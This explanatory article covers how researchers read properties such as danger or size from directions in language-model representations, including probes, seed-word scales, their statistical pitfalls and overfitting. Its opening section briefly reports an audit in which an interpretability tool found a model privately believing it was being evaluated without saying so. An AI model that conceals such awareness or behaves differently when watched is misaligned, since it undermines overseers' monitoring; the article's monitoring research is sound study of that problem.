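# When a direction in a language model's representations shows what the model encodes

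## What a direction is and how reading one can go wrong

A language model turns each word it processes into a vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers try to read properties off these vectors, such as how dangerous an animal is, how formal a word sounds, or whether a statement is true. A common method is to draw a line through the vector space from one extreme of the property to the other and measure where each vector falls along it. Every vector has a position along the line, so the method returns a number even when the model has learned nothing about the property. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) asked when such a line shows what a model truly "knows" about a property, and when the people reading it are "misled by noise in our tool".

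Erk and Apidianaki had in mind linguists and cognitive scientists, who treat a model as a compact record of what many people have written. The question has since come up in AI safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wants monitors that inspect a model's internal vectors directly. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning and answers may catch less. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates internal vectors into sentences. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers used it to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write so. The tool produces text rather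 than a position on a line, but its training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Erk and Apidianaki's worry applies to it too. Errors do more harm in a monitor than in a ranking of clothes by wealth, because they lead to missed or false warnings.

### Vectors, hidden states and projection

The simplest representations are fixed word vectors. GloVe, one of the sets that Erk and Apidianaki used, gives each word 300 numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of web text. "Seal" has the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the stamp.

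A language model computes its vectors afresh for every text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each, and passes these through a stack of layers that revise them. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to what was already there:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for a token at layer $\ell$, and $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is what that layer contributes. Because layers also move information between tokens, "seal" in a sentence about fish ends up with a different hidden state from "seal" in a sentence about envelopes. The word "representation" covers both hidden states and fixed word vectors.

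A direction is one more vector in the same space, which a researcher uses as a scale. The position of a representation $h$ along a direction $d$ is its projection:

$$\text{proj}_d(h) = \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The dot product $h \cdot d$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of $d$.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "safe" at (1, 1) and "dangerous" at (5, 4). Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction (4, 3), whose length is 5. If "tiger" is at (6, 2), its projection onto this direction is (6×4 + 2×3)/5 = 6. If "rabbit" is at (2, 1), its projection is (2×4 + 1×3)/5 = 2.2. The tiger scores as more dangerous than the rabbit, as it should. But if "Tuesday" is at (3, 6), its projection is (3×4 + 6×3)/5 = 6, the same as the tiger's, even though a day of the week isn't dangerous.

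You can't detect the mistake from the projection, because the step from "Tuesday" to "tiger" is (3, −4), which is at right angles to the direction. A projection discards everything at right angles to its direction, which is one dimension out of two here and would be 299 out of 300 in a 300-dimensional space.

### Three ways to get a direction

The oldest recipe uses seed words, chosen to mark the two ends of the scale. For danger, Erk and Apidianaki give the example of "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other. With $k$ pairs, where $p_i$ is the vector of the word at the high end and $n_i$ that of its opposite, the direction is the averaged difference:

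$$d_{\text{seed}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - n_i)$$

A single pair would be a poor guide, because "deadly" and "harmless" differ in more than danger. Erk and Apidianaki note that the difference vectors can vary considerably between pairs, and that averaging them gives a more stable estimate.

The mean difference does the same job with whole examples, usually sentences. Let $P$ be a set of examples with the property and $N$ a set without it:

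$$d_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

If each seed word appears in only one pair, the seed formula is a special case of this one, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Shuffling the partners therefore doesn't change the direction. The choice of words in each group does matter, and with three words in each group, each word has a third of its group's weight.

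A probe learns its direction. The researcher freezes the language model, collects hidden states with known labels, and trains a small second model to predict the labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method back to studies of word vectors in 2015. In the linear, yes-or-no case the probe computes

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The weight vector $w$ then serves as the direction. Accuracy on examples that played no part in the training is the usual measure of success.

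*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why the three results are not estimates of the same thing. A mean difference is the displacement from one group of vectors to another, while probe weights are a rule for turning a vector into a score. The two change differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first number of every vector in the example above, the displacement from "safe" to "dangerous" becomes (8, 3), but a probe with weights (4, 3) needs new weights of (2, 3) to keep its old scores. The two vectors were identical before the change and now point in different directions. The ranking can also change. "Tiger" and "Tuesday" were tied before, but projected onto the new displacement they score about 11.9 and 7.7, even though the stretched vectors contain the same information.

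How much this matters depends on where in the model a researcher looks. Inside attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, a researcher can stretch certain vectors and compensate elsewhere without changing any output. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles measured there reflect one choice of coordinates rather than the model. This stretching doesn't affect the running sum of layer outputs, where most researchers take their readings, so it is no reason to distrust angles measured in that sum.

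### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect danger, or any other property, to lie along a line is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, describe it as the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its representation space. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes it in terms of projection, where a given property has a single direction along which the projection rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property.

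Researchers increasingly use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" but don't agree on what it means. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They separate a strong version, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version is false, because several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and a single line can't represent that. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a feature without a linear direction was not one of the "some". They recommend making the claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The choice of dataset can change the result considerably. GloVe vectors, for example, solved 75% of the word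 analogies in one test ("man is to king as woman is to what?") and under 30% in a larger one.

There are two theoretical arguments for expecting linear structure, and both start from how a language model produces its output. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look at the last step. The model holds a vector $f(x)$ for the context and a stored vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$. Dividing the probabilities of two words and taking the logarithm leaves

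$$\ln \frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big)$$

If the odds of male against female are the same whichever pair of words expresses them, in every context $x$ that leaves gender open, then "man" minus "woman" must have the same dot product with $f(x)$ as "king" minus "queen" in all those contexts. The two differences are therefore identical, and so parallel, within the part of the space that the vectors $f(x)$ for those contexts span.

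Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that equal odds is a strong assumption, and their second argument does not need it. When the context determines the gender, training pushes the probability of the wrong word toward zero. For every pair of words, the model then has to separate the same two groups of contexts. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights, is known to settle on the boundary with the widest margin between such groups. The difference between the two words' vectors therefore ends up pointing the same way for every pair. The proof assumes that the context vectors stay fixed, but they change during real training.

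Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, appeal to architecture instead. The parts of a transformer pass information to one another largely through linear maps, and their theorem is that anything a linear map reads must lie in the same subspace in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In a run where the model learned a nonlinear solution, it reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other runs, a circular arrangement of the numbers emerged anyway, and the linear probe succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that linear output layers encourage linear structure. But the theorem covers only features that a linear map can already read, so it doesn't resolve the dispute over whether danger or truth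 is such a feature.

The theory also does not fully match the experiments. Lee and colleagues point out that mathematical results like Jiang's concern the final layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this difference. The hypothesis makes it reasonable to look for a direction, but it does not guarantee that the vector a researcher computes from six seed words is the right one.

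### Decodable, encoded, used

"The model represents danger" can mean at least three things. A property is decodable if a researcher can predict it from the model's representations on examples not used to fit the predictor. It is encoded if it is decodable because of what the model learned, not because of the measuring tool or the input alone. It is used if the model's output depends on it.

Suppose a typist copies business letters in Hungarian without understanding a word. Anyone who reads Hungarian can sort the copies into complaints and orders, so the difference is decodable from the typist's work, but it comes from the originals, not from anything the typist has learned. Ten years later, the typist has picked up enough Hungarian to recognise a complaint at a glance. That knowledge corresponds to "encoded", but the typist still copies complaints and orders letter for letter, without using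 it.

Formal definitions tend to capture two of the three claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and by their definition a feature has formed at a layer if some linear function of the hidden states predicts it with an error below a set tolerance:

$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

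This formula defines decodability. It doesn't refer to training, so a network with random weights can satisfy it whenever the input reveals the property, and Belinkov reports several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from random features. Showing that a property is encoded as well as decodable requires a comparison, usually between a probe on hidden states and a probe on something simpler, such as fixed word vectors. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) argues that this comparison is too crude, because it cannot show whether the hidden states predict the part of the property that word identity leaves unexplained. The paper's method measures only what the hidden states add to the baseline. With this method, information such as part of speech turned out to be accessible in deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

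Encoded information goes unused often enough that neuroscientists were warning about it before language models were widely studied. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) observes that finding information in brain activity does not show that the activity serves to convey it to other parts of the brain. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the category of a seen object across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

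Language models show a similar gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained on data in which a linguistic property never varied. For example, every sentence might have the same tense, so learning tense would not help the model with its task. Probes still recovered these properties about as well as they did from models with ordinary training, partly because the models started from pretrained word vectors that already contained some of the information.

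*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. The claim that it is necessary needs care in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers swapped hidden states between runs of image models that count objects, to see which states affected the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors for the objects, but swapping those vectors made no difference. In the middle layers, swapping the object vectors changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. Perhaps the middle vectors carried only an intermediate signal, or held the count in a form the probe could not read. Either way, a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information.

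Which claim a researcher needs depends on the purpose. In a footnote, Erk and Apidianaki set aside the question of whether the model uses the direction, since a linguist who wants to know what a model has absorbed about danger needs only that the direction really encodes danger. Building a monitor is harder, because a direction that responds to the word "deceive" in a user's message is tracking the input and may not respond when the model itself misleads.

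### Five errors

Five errors can leave a researcher with a plausible number and a wrong conclusion about it.

1. Sampling error: the direction depends on which seed words or examples the researcher happened to choose, and an equally sensible choice would have pointed elsewhere.
2. Overfitting: a direction with hundreds of adjustable numbers can match a small set of labels that contain no pattern at all, as Erk and Apidianaki found when they scrambled their human ratings and still got a perfect fit.
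3. Structure inherited from the input: the text itself gives the property away, so the same reading would work on a network that had learned nothing.
4. Confounding: the examples with the property also share something else, such as their topic or how common their words are, and the direction tracks that.
5. Information the model does not use: the property is there and the direction finds it, but the output would be the same without it, which researchers check by removing the direction while the model runs.

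## Scales of size and danger built from opposite words

Dolphins and alligators are roughly the same size, but alligators are far more dangerous to people. The distance between two word vectors can't express both facts, because it only measures how related the words are overall. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each property its own direction, one from "small" to "big" and another from "safe" to "dangerous". They built the directions with the seed-word recipe and tested them against the judgements of 1,400 people.

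They used GloVe vectors and relied on intuition to choose three seed words for each end of a scale. For size, these were "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They then averaged the nine differences between vectors from opposite ends.

The words to place on the scales came from nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most categories had 50 words. There were 17 properties, including size, danger, wetness and political leaning, but many of the 153 combinations of category and property make no sense, such as rating first names from cold to hot. Grand and colleagues picked 56 combinations, partly by their own judgement and partly by asking 50 people which ones they would use. For each combination, 25 people then placed every word on a slider with the seed words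 at its two ends. The researchers dropped four combinations, including clothing by size, because the raters agreed too little, which left 52.

The median correlation between the projections and the average human ratings was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was above 0.5 for 25 of the 52 combinations. Results varied widely, with 0.94 for first names by gender and −0.15 for cities by cost, where the projections tended slightly to reverse the human ratings. A more forgiving measure is how often the projections and the human ratings put two words in the same order. Its median was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

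The published version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022), compared each result with 10,000 random shufflings of the words. Both measures clearly beat the shuffles in 32 of the 52 combinations. Removing the ten most extreme words from each of these 32 lowered the median correlation by only 0.14, so the results did not depend entirely on extreme cases such as whales and mice. Subtracting one end of the scale from the other mattered much more. When the researchers projected words onto one end alone, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation dropped to 0.06. The vector for "big" presumably holds much besides size, and subtracting "small" cancels what the two words share.

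### The adjustment for disagreement among raters

If people can't agree on how dangerous a wolf is, no scale can match their ratings perfectly, so 0.47 may undersell the method. The preprint corrects for this. For each combination, Grand and colleagues correlated every rater's answers with the average of the other raters and took the mean of those correlations, $c$, as the ceiling. They squared the scale's own correlation $r$, which gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the scale accounts for, and divided it by the square of the ceiling. Then they took the square root, and set any result above 1 to 1:

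$$r_{\text{adj}} = \min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{c^2}}\right)$$

Suppose a scale correlates with the ratings at 0.6, and the ceiling, which is a typical rater's correlation with the ratings, is 0.8. The scale accounts for 36% of the variation and the typical rater for 64%. Dividing 0.36 by 0.64 and taking the square root gives an adjusted correlation of 0.75. Across the 52 combinations, the median ceiling was 0.76, and the adjustment raised the median correlation from 0.47 to 0.61.

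In the published article, the adjusted figure is 0.52 because Grand and colleagues changed how they calculated the ceiling. They split the raters into two halves, averaged the ratings within each half, and correlated the two averages. The median ceiling rose to 0.94. They preferred this method as more conservative, since a higher ceiling means a smaller correction. It is also fairer, because the scale was used to predict the average rating of about 25 people. That average is much steadier than any one person's ratings, so using one person's agreement with the group sets the ceiling too low.

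Disagreement among people explains very little of the gap between 0.47 and 1, because the ceiling was 0.94. The scales also did not fail mainly where people disagreed, since a combination's correlation was only modestly related to its ceiling (0.39). Most of the shortfall must come from the vectors or the directions.

### Different seeds, different directions

In the two-number example from the previous section, "safe" at (1, 1) and "dangerous" at (5, 4) gave the direction (4, 3). A researcher who prefers "harmless" at (1, 0) and "deadly" at (1, 5) gets (0, 5) instead. The choice decides whether the tiger at (6, 2) is more dangerous than a wasp at (3, 5):

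| Seed pair | Direction | Tiger | Wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, dangerous | (4, 3) | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| harmless, deadly | (0, 5) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| average of both | (2, 4) | 4.5 | 5.8 |

Averaging puts the wasp ahead here, but a third pair could reverse the order again.

A common measure of how closely two directions agree is their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two seed pairs above, it is 15/25, or 0.6. Grand and colleagues found a similar value for real seeds. They compared each of the nine differences behind a scale with the average of the other eight, and the mean cosine was 0.533. When they compared one scale's differences with another scale's average, the mean was 0.095.

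Even 0.533 flatters the seeds. Nine differences between six words have to share end points, and two differences that both start from "small" point partly the same way for that reason alone. Six vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, have nothing in common, yet the same calculation gives them a cosine of

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{44}} \approx 0.43$$

Here $\sqrt{2}$ is the length of one difference, $\sqrt{44}$ is the length of the sum of the other eight, and 4 is their dot product, so their cosine is $4/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{44}) \approx 0.43$. Compared with this value, a cosine of 0.533 suggests that the directions given by single seed pairs for danger or size are only weakly aligned.

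The choice of seed words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed lists from 18 papers that measure social bias in word vectors. They imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of history books and biographies portray women more negatively than reviews of romance novels. The two genres looked alike with some published lists of female words but differed clearly with others. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the written description because the original code was not public, and reproduced most of the results, including the large differences between lists of female words.

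Some word lists also build in the association they are meant to measure. One published list for domestic work contains "mom" and "mum", so a scale that uses it will associate women with housework regardless of what is in the texts. Adding more words of the same kind would not help, because the problem is confounding rather than an unlucky sample.

### Two checks on seed words

Antoniak and Mimno propose a check called coherence. A researcher builds the direction from two groups of seed words, ranks every word in the vocabulary along it by cosine similarity, and finds the average rank of each group. Coherence is the difference between the two averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, career words against family words scored 0.933, while common Black surnames against common white surnames scored 0.050. A low score is expected for the surnames because "Harris"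 and "Robinson" are on both lists.

The coherence check is lenient because it tests the direction on the same words used to build it. A direction from one group's average to another's always gives the second group the higher average projection. High coherence therefore shows that the two groups are far apart, which they can be without being opposites. Antoniak and Mimno generated random word lists for comparison, and one pair contrasted "mile", "yards" and "feet" with "example", "instance" and "explanation". This pair had a coherence of 1.000 after rounding, although the two lists are not opposite ends of any scale.

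Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, use a stricter check called self-consistency. They leave one seed word out, build the direction from the rest, and take the cosine between the missing word and the direction. The cosine should be positive for a word from the high end and negative for a word from the low end. They repeat this for every seed word, flip the sign of the low-end cosines, and average the cosines for each end separately. A scale passes if neither average is below zero.

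They started with 723 scales, built from seed words in WordNet, a dictionary database that records opposites. Only 503 passed with GloVe vectors. Scales for spatial directions, such as east against west and left against right, were among the worst failures, perhaps because it is hard to tell from text alone which is which. Only 393 passed with hidden states taken from BERT, an early transformer model, on random sentences.

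Such models have trouble telling opposites apart because opposites appear in the same sentences. For example, "hot" and "cold" fit "the soup was ___" equally well. Lucy and colleagues therefore hid each seed word, had BERT predict it, and kept the sentences where BERT gave its synonyms a higher probability than its opposites. They also rescaled the vectors so that each number had an average of zero, because the check depends on where zero lies. If all the seeds sit on the "dangerous" side of zero, "harmless" fails the check even when it is well below "deadly". With both changes, 512 scales passed the check.

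Even on a scale that passes, a word can lie near one end without having the property that end names. When Lucy and colleagues placed occupations on the scales that passed, health workers landed near "unhealthy", "pathologic" and "asthmatic". The vectors associate doctors with sickness because doctors work among sick people, not because they are unusually sick.

### From word vectors to hidden states

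Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to the hidden states of four open models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3. The models had 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The human data came from a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each of 360 words on each scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline used 32 of the survey's scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard.

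Because hidden states depend on the surrounding text, the researchers put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens and all four prompts. They used a layer about a third of the way through the smaller Llama model and one halfway through the larger. They built each scale's direction from ten pairs of opposite words, using the same prompts and averaging.

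In the Llama models, the correlations with human ratings ran from above 0.3 for the weakest scale to above 0.8 for the strongest. The Qwen models gave similar results. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) had earlier tested 301 of the words on 28 scales using only the models' starting vectors, before any layer has run, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. So a good part of the agreement is already present before the model processes any text. The two ranges come from different models and slightly different word lists, so we can't tell from them exactly how much the layers add.

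The scales are far from independent. People who call a thing soft also tend to call it kind. Across pairs of scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the cosine between two directions closely followed the correlation between the matching human ratings. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. If the 32 scales were at right angles, three components would account for about 9% of the variation. The first three components accounted for more than 45% in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger. The first component corresponds closely to good against bad, as it has in studies of human ratings since the 1950s.

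This overlap affects what the models write. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked each model whether it associated a word more with one end of a scale or the other, and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. They then asked again while steering the model, which means adding the direction for a different scale to the word's hidden states. In their example, pushing "piano" toward "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call it "soft". The size and sign of this spillover followed the cosine between the two scales. Spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but steering's effect on the intended scale was also about ten times smaller. Because steering had less effect on the larger model in general, its smaller spillover isn't evidence that it separates the properties more.

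Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that properties such as true–false and safe–dangerous may be easier to audit if they share a small subspace, which could help safety work. But the same overlap could cause false alarms in monitoring, because a danger score might rise when a text is merely unpleasant.

### Wise, or only good?

Because the scales overlap, a high correlation with human ratings on one scale is weaker evidence that the model encodes that particular property. People rate wise things as good and foolish things as bad, so a model that had learned only to tell good from bad could place words on a wise–foolish scale and agree with people fairly well. The spillover result is also consistent with this explanation, because directions that all contain a large share of good–bad would affect one another.

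The simplest test is to project the 360 words onto the good–bad direction and correlate the result with the human ratings of wisdom. If good–bad predicts those ratings as well as wise–foolish does, then the wise–foolish direction's match with them isn't evidence that it captures anything beyond good–bad. Kozlowski and Boutyline report how well each direction matches the ratings for its own scale but not for the other 31, although their data would allow it.

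A partial correlation goes further by asking how much agreement remains once goodness is held constant. Let $x$ be the projection onto wise–foolish, $y$ the human ratings of wisdom, and $z$ the human ratings of goodness:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the projection correlates with human ratings of wisdom at 0.6, and those ratings correlate with human ratings of goodness at 0.8. If the projection correlates with goodness at 0.7, its partial correlation with wisdom, controlling for goodness, is 0.09, so goodness accounts for nearly all the agreement. If it correlates with goodness at only 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.51, and most of the agreement remains. The test works best with many words that people rate differently on the two properties, such as "puppy", which most people would call good but not wise.

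*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related check that projects the same inputs onto a "judgment axis" and onto an axis built from 80 emotionally charged words, then correlates the two sets of projections. The correlation measures how much the two directions overlap, but determining which one better matches human ratings requires comparing both with those ratings.

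A serious objection to subtracting goodness is that being good may be part of what people mean by "wise", so the subtraction would remove some of the property itself. Kozlowski and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they applied whitening, a transformation that removes the variation that directions share, to the starting vectors, average agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap is part of the meaning and not noise. But the same drop would occur if several scales had been matching human ratings mainly through good–bad, so the result is consistent with both explanations. A low partial correlation shows that the original correlation was not evidence that a model has a concept of wisdom, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

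Scales for physical properties such as wetness and size probably pick up less of the difference between good and bad, because these properties have less to do with being good. The cosine of 0.095 between scales in GloVe also suggests this. But that figure comes from single seed pairs, and noise in a single pair pulls a cosine toward zero, so scales averaged over several pairs probably overlap more.

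### Agreement with people as a standard

Unlike methods that learn from human ratings, semantic projection doesn't use the ratings to set the direction, so overfitting can't explain why its results match them. The match shows that the vectors hold something close to what people believe about a property, but that isn't the right thing to check for every purpose. Erk and Apidianaki point out that human judgements are the natural standard for cognitive scientists, who want to know what people think, while social scientists often study prejudice, which their raters may share.

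Agreement also varies with the topic. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared public word vectors with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people. The two matched closely on average across seventeen dimensions, but much better for gender than for race. The weaker match for race could mean that the vectors encode less about race. It could equally come from poor seeds, like the surname lists that shared "Harris" and "Robinson", or from survey respondents being more guarded about race than people writing on the web.

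The right standard depends on the claim being tested. To test whether vectors hold the real sizes of animals, a researcher could compare projections with body weights, and for the cost of cities, with price indexes. To test whether a direction matches the model's own judgments, a researcher should compare projections with the model's answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline collected such answers for all 360 words before steering, but used them only as a baseline.

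A low correlation is harder to interpret than a high one. When cities were rated by cost, the correlation with human ratings was −0.15. Either the GloVe vectors contained little information about prices, or they contained plenty and the seed words defined the wrong direction. One way to find out is to fit the direction to the human ratings.

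## Scales fitted to human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki fitted directions to the ratings that Grand and colleagues collected. They used six of the 56 combinations of category and property to choose their settings and reported results for the other 50. They rescaled the ratings for each combination to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so most ratings lie between −2 and 2.

### Four ways to fit a direction

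Jameel and Schockaert (2016), in *Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning*, learned a space of vectors and the directions in it together. Erk and Apidianaki adapted their method but kept the word vectors fixed, because those vectors are what they wanted to study, and learned only the direction. If $w_i$ is the vector of a word and $y_i$ its average rating, they look for the direction $f$ that minimises

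$$J_{\text{fit}} = \sum_i \big(w_i \cdot f - c\,y_i - b\big)^2$$

The constants $c$ and $b$ let the scores have a different unit and zero from the ratings. The score here is the dot product without division by the length of $f$, so a longer $f$ spreads the words' scores further apart.

Erk and Apidianaki call this version FIT. Three other versions bring the seed words back in:

- FIT+SW treats the seeds as extra rated words. Those at the high end get a made-up rating just above the highest real one, and those at the low end get one just below the lowest.
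- FIT+SD adds a penalty for pointing away from the seed direction $d$, so the quantity to minimise becomes $\alpha J_{\text{fit}} + (1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(d,f)\big)$.
- FIT+S does both.

For FIT+S with GloVe, the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.05. The ratings have more influence than one would expect from such a small value, because $J_{\text{fit}}$ sums errors over dozens of words while the cosine penalty is at most 2.

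To test each version, Erk and Apidianaki split the words of a combination into five parts, fitted the direction on four parts and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. They did this with GloVe vectors and with hidden states from BERT and from RoBERTa, a model of the same type. For the hidden states, they averaged the top four layers over up to ten sentences per word. The scores below are the share of word pairs that a scale puts in the same order as people do:

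| | Seeds only | FIT | FIT+SW | FIT+SD | FIT+S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Random scores got 0.49. Ranking the words by how often they occur in a large collection of text got 0.58, so a direction fitted to ratings alone did worse than word frequency.

FIT+S beat the seeds in all 50 combinations with GloVe. In the fifth of combinations where the seeds did worst, the average gain was 27.3 points. For sports by speed, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.78. In the fifth where the seeds did best, the average gain was 1.7 points. Erk and Apidianaki also tried two properties of style, complexity and formality, using over a thousand rated words for each. The GloVe seeds already scored 0.74 for complexity and 0.73 for formality, and FIT+S did slightly worse, at 0.72 and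 0.69.

### Nonsense ratings fit perfectly too

Erk and Apidianaki suspected that FIT was too flexible. They fitted it to all the ratings for each combination and got a perfect fit every time. They then shuffled the ratings among the words, so that "goldfish" might receive the size rating for "whale", and again got a perfect fit every time.

The algebra makes this unavoidable. Take the two-number vectors from earlier, with "tiger" at (6, 2) and "rabbit" at (2, 1), and suppose people rate their danger at 5 and 1. With $c = 1$ and $b = 0$, the direction $(f_1, f_2)$ has to satisfy

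$$6f_1 + 2f_2 = 5, \qquad 2f_1 + f_2 = 1$$

and (1.5, −2) does so exactly. If we swap the ratings, so that the rabbit is the dangerous one, (−4.5, 14) fits exactly as well. The trouble starts with a word nobody rated. The wasp at (3, 5) scores −5.5 on one direction and 56.5 on the other, though the ratings only went from 1 to 5.

Two rated words use up both numbers of a two-number direction. Most of Grand and colleagues' categories have 50 words, and a GloVe direction has 300 numbers. If we stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, a perfect fit means $Wf = y$. As long as no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others, this equation has a solution for every possible list of ratings $y$:

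$$f = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}y$$

It also has infinitely many others, as *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) points out for linear models in general. Fifty vectors leave 250 dimensions at right angles to all of them. We can add any vector $g$ from those dimensions to $f$ without changing any rated word's score, because $g \cdot w_i = 0$ for each one. But a new word's score changes by $g \cdot w_{\text{new}}$, which is usually not zero, and the ratings don't determine which $g$ to choose.

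Fitting $f$ by gradient descent can make this worse. Each step only adds multiples of the rated words' vectors to $f$, so any part of the starting vector at right angles to them stays in the result. A random starting vector therefore adds noise to new words' scores, while starting from zero gives the shortest $f$ that fits the ratings perfectly.

A shortage of ratings can't be the whole explanation. For formality, each round had about 1,000 words to fit and GloVe had only 300 dimensions, yet FIT scored 0.53. The constant $c$ may be responsible. If the computer learns $c$ along with $f$, it can bring the error close to zero for any ratings by shrinking $f$, $c$ and $b$ together. Turning the scores back into ratings then requires dividing by a tiny number, which magnifies every small error.

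### Why the seeds help only in combination

With GloVe, adding the seeds as words did not improve FIT's score, and adding them as a direction only raised it to the score of the seeds alone. Adding both raised it to 0.80. Erk and Apidianaki say the seeds give the fit the guidance it lacks, but their formulas suggest a more specific reason for the improvement.

Once the seeds count as rated words, a perfect fit fixes the gap between the scores of the high and low seeds at $cR$, where $R$ is the gap between their made-up ratings. The seed direction $d$ is the average difference between those same words, so $f \cdot d = cR$, and therefore

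$$\cos(d, f) = \frac{cR}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

The lengths of $d$ and $R$ don't change during fitting, so only shortening $f$ relative to $c$ can raise the cosine. The penalty for pointing away from the seeds therefore becomes a penalty on length, which is a standard remedy for overfitting. It also removes the benefit of shrinking $c$.

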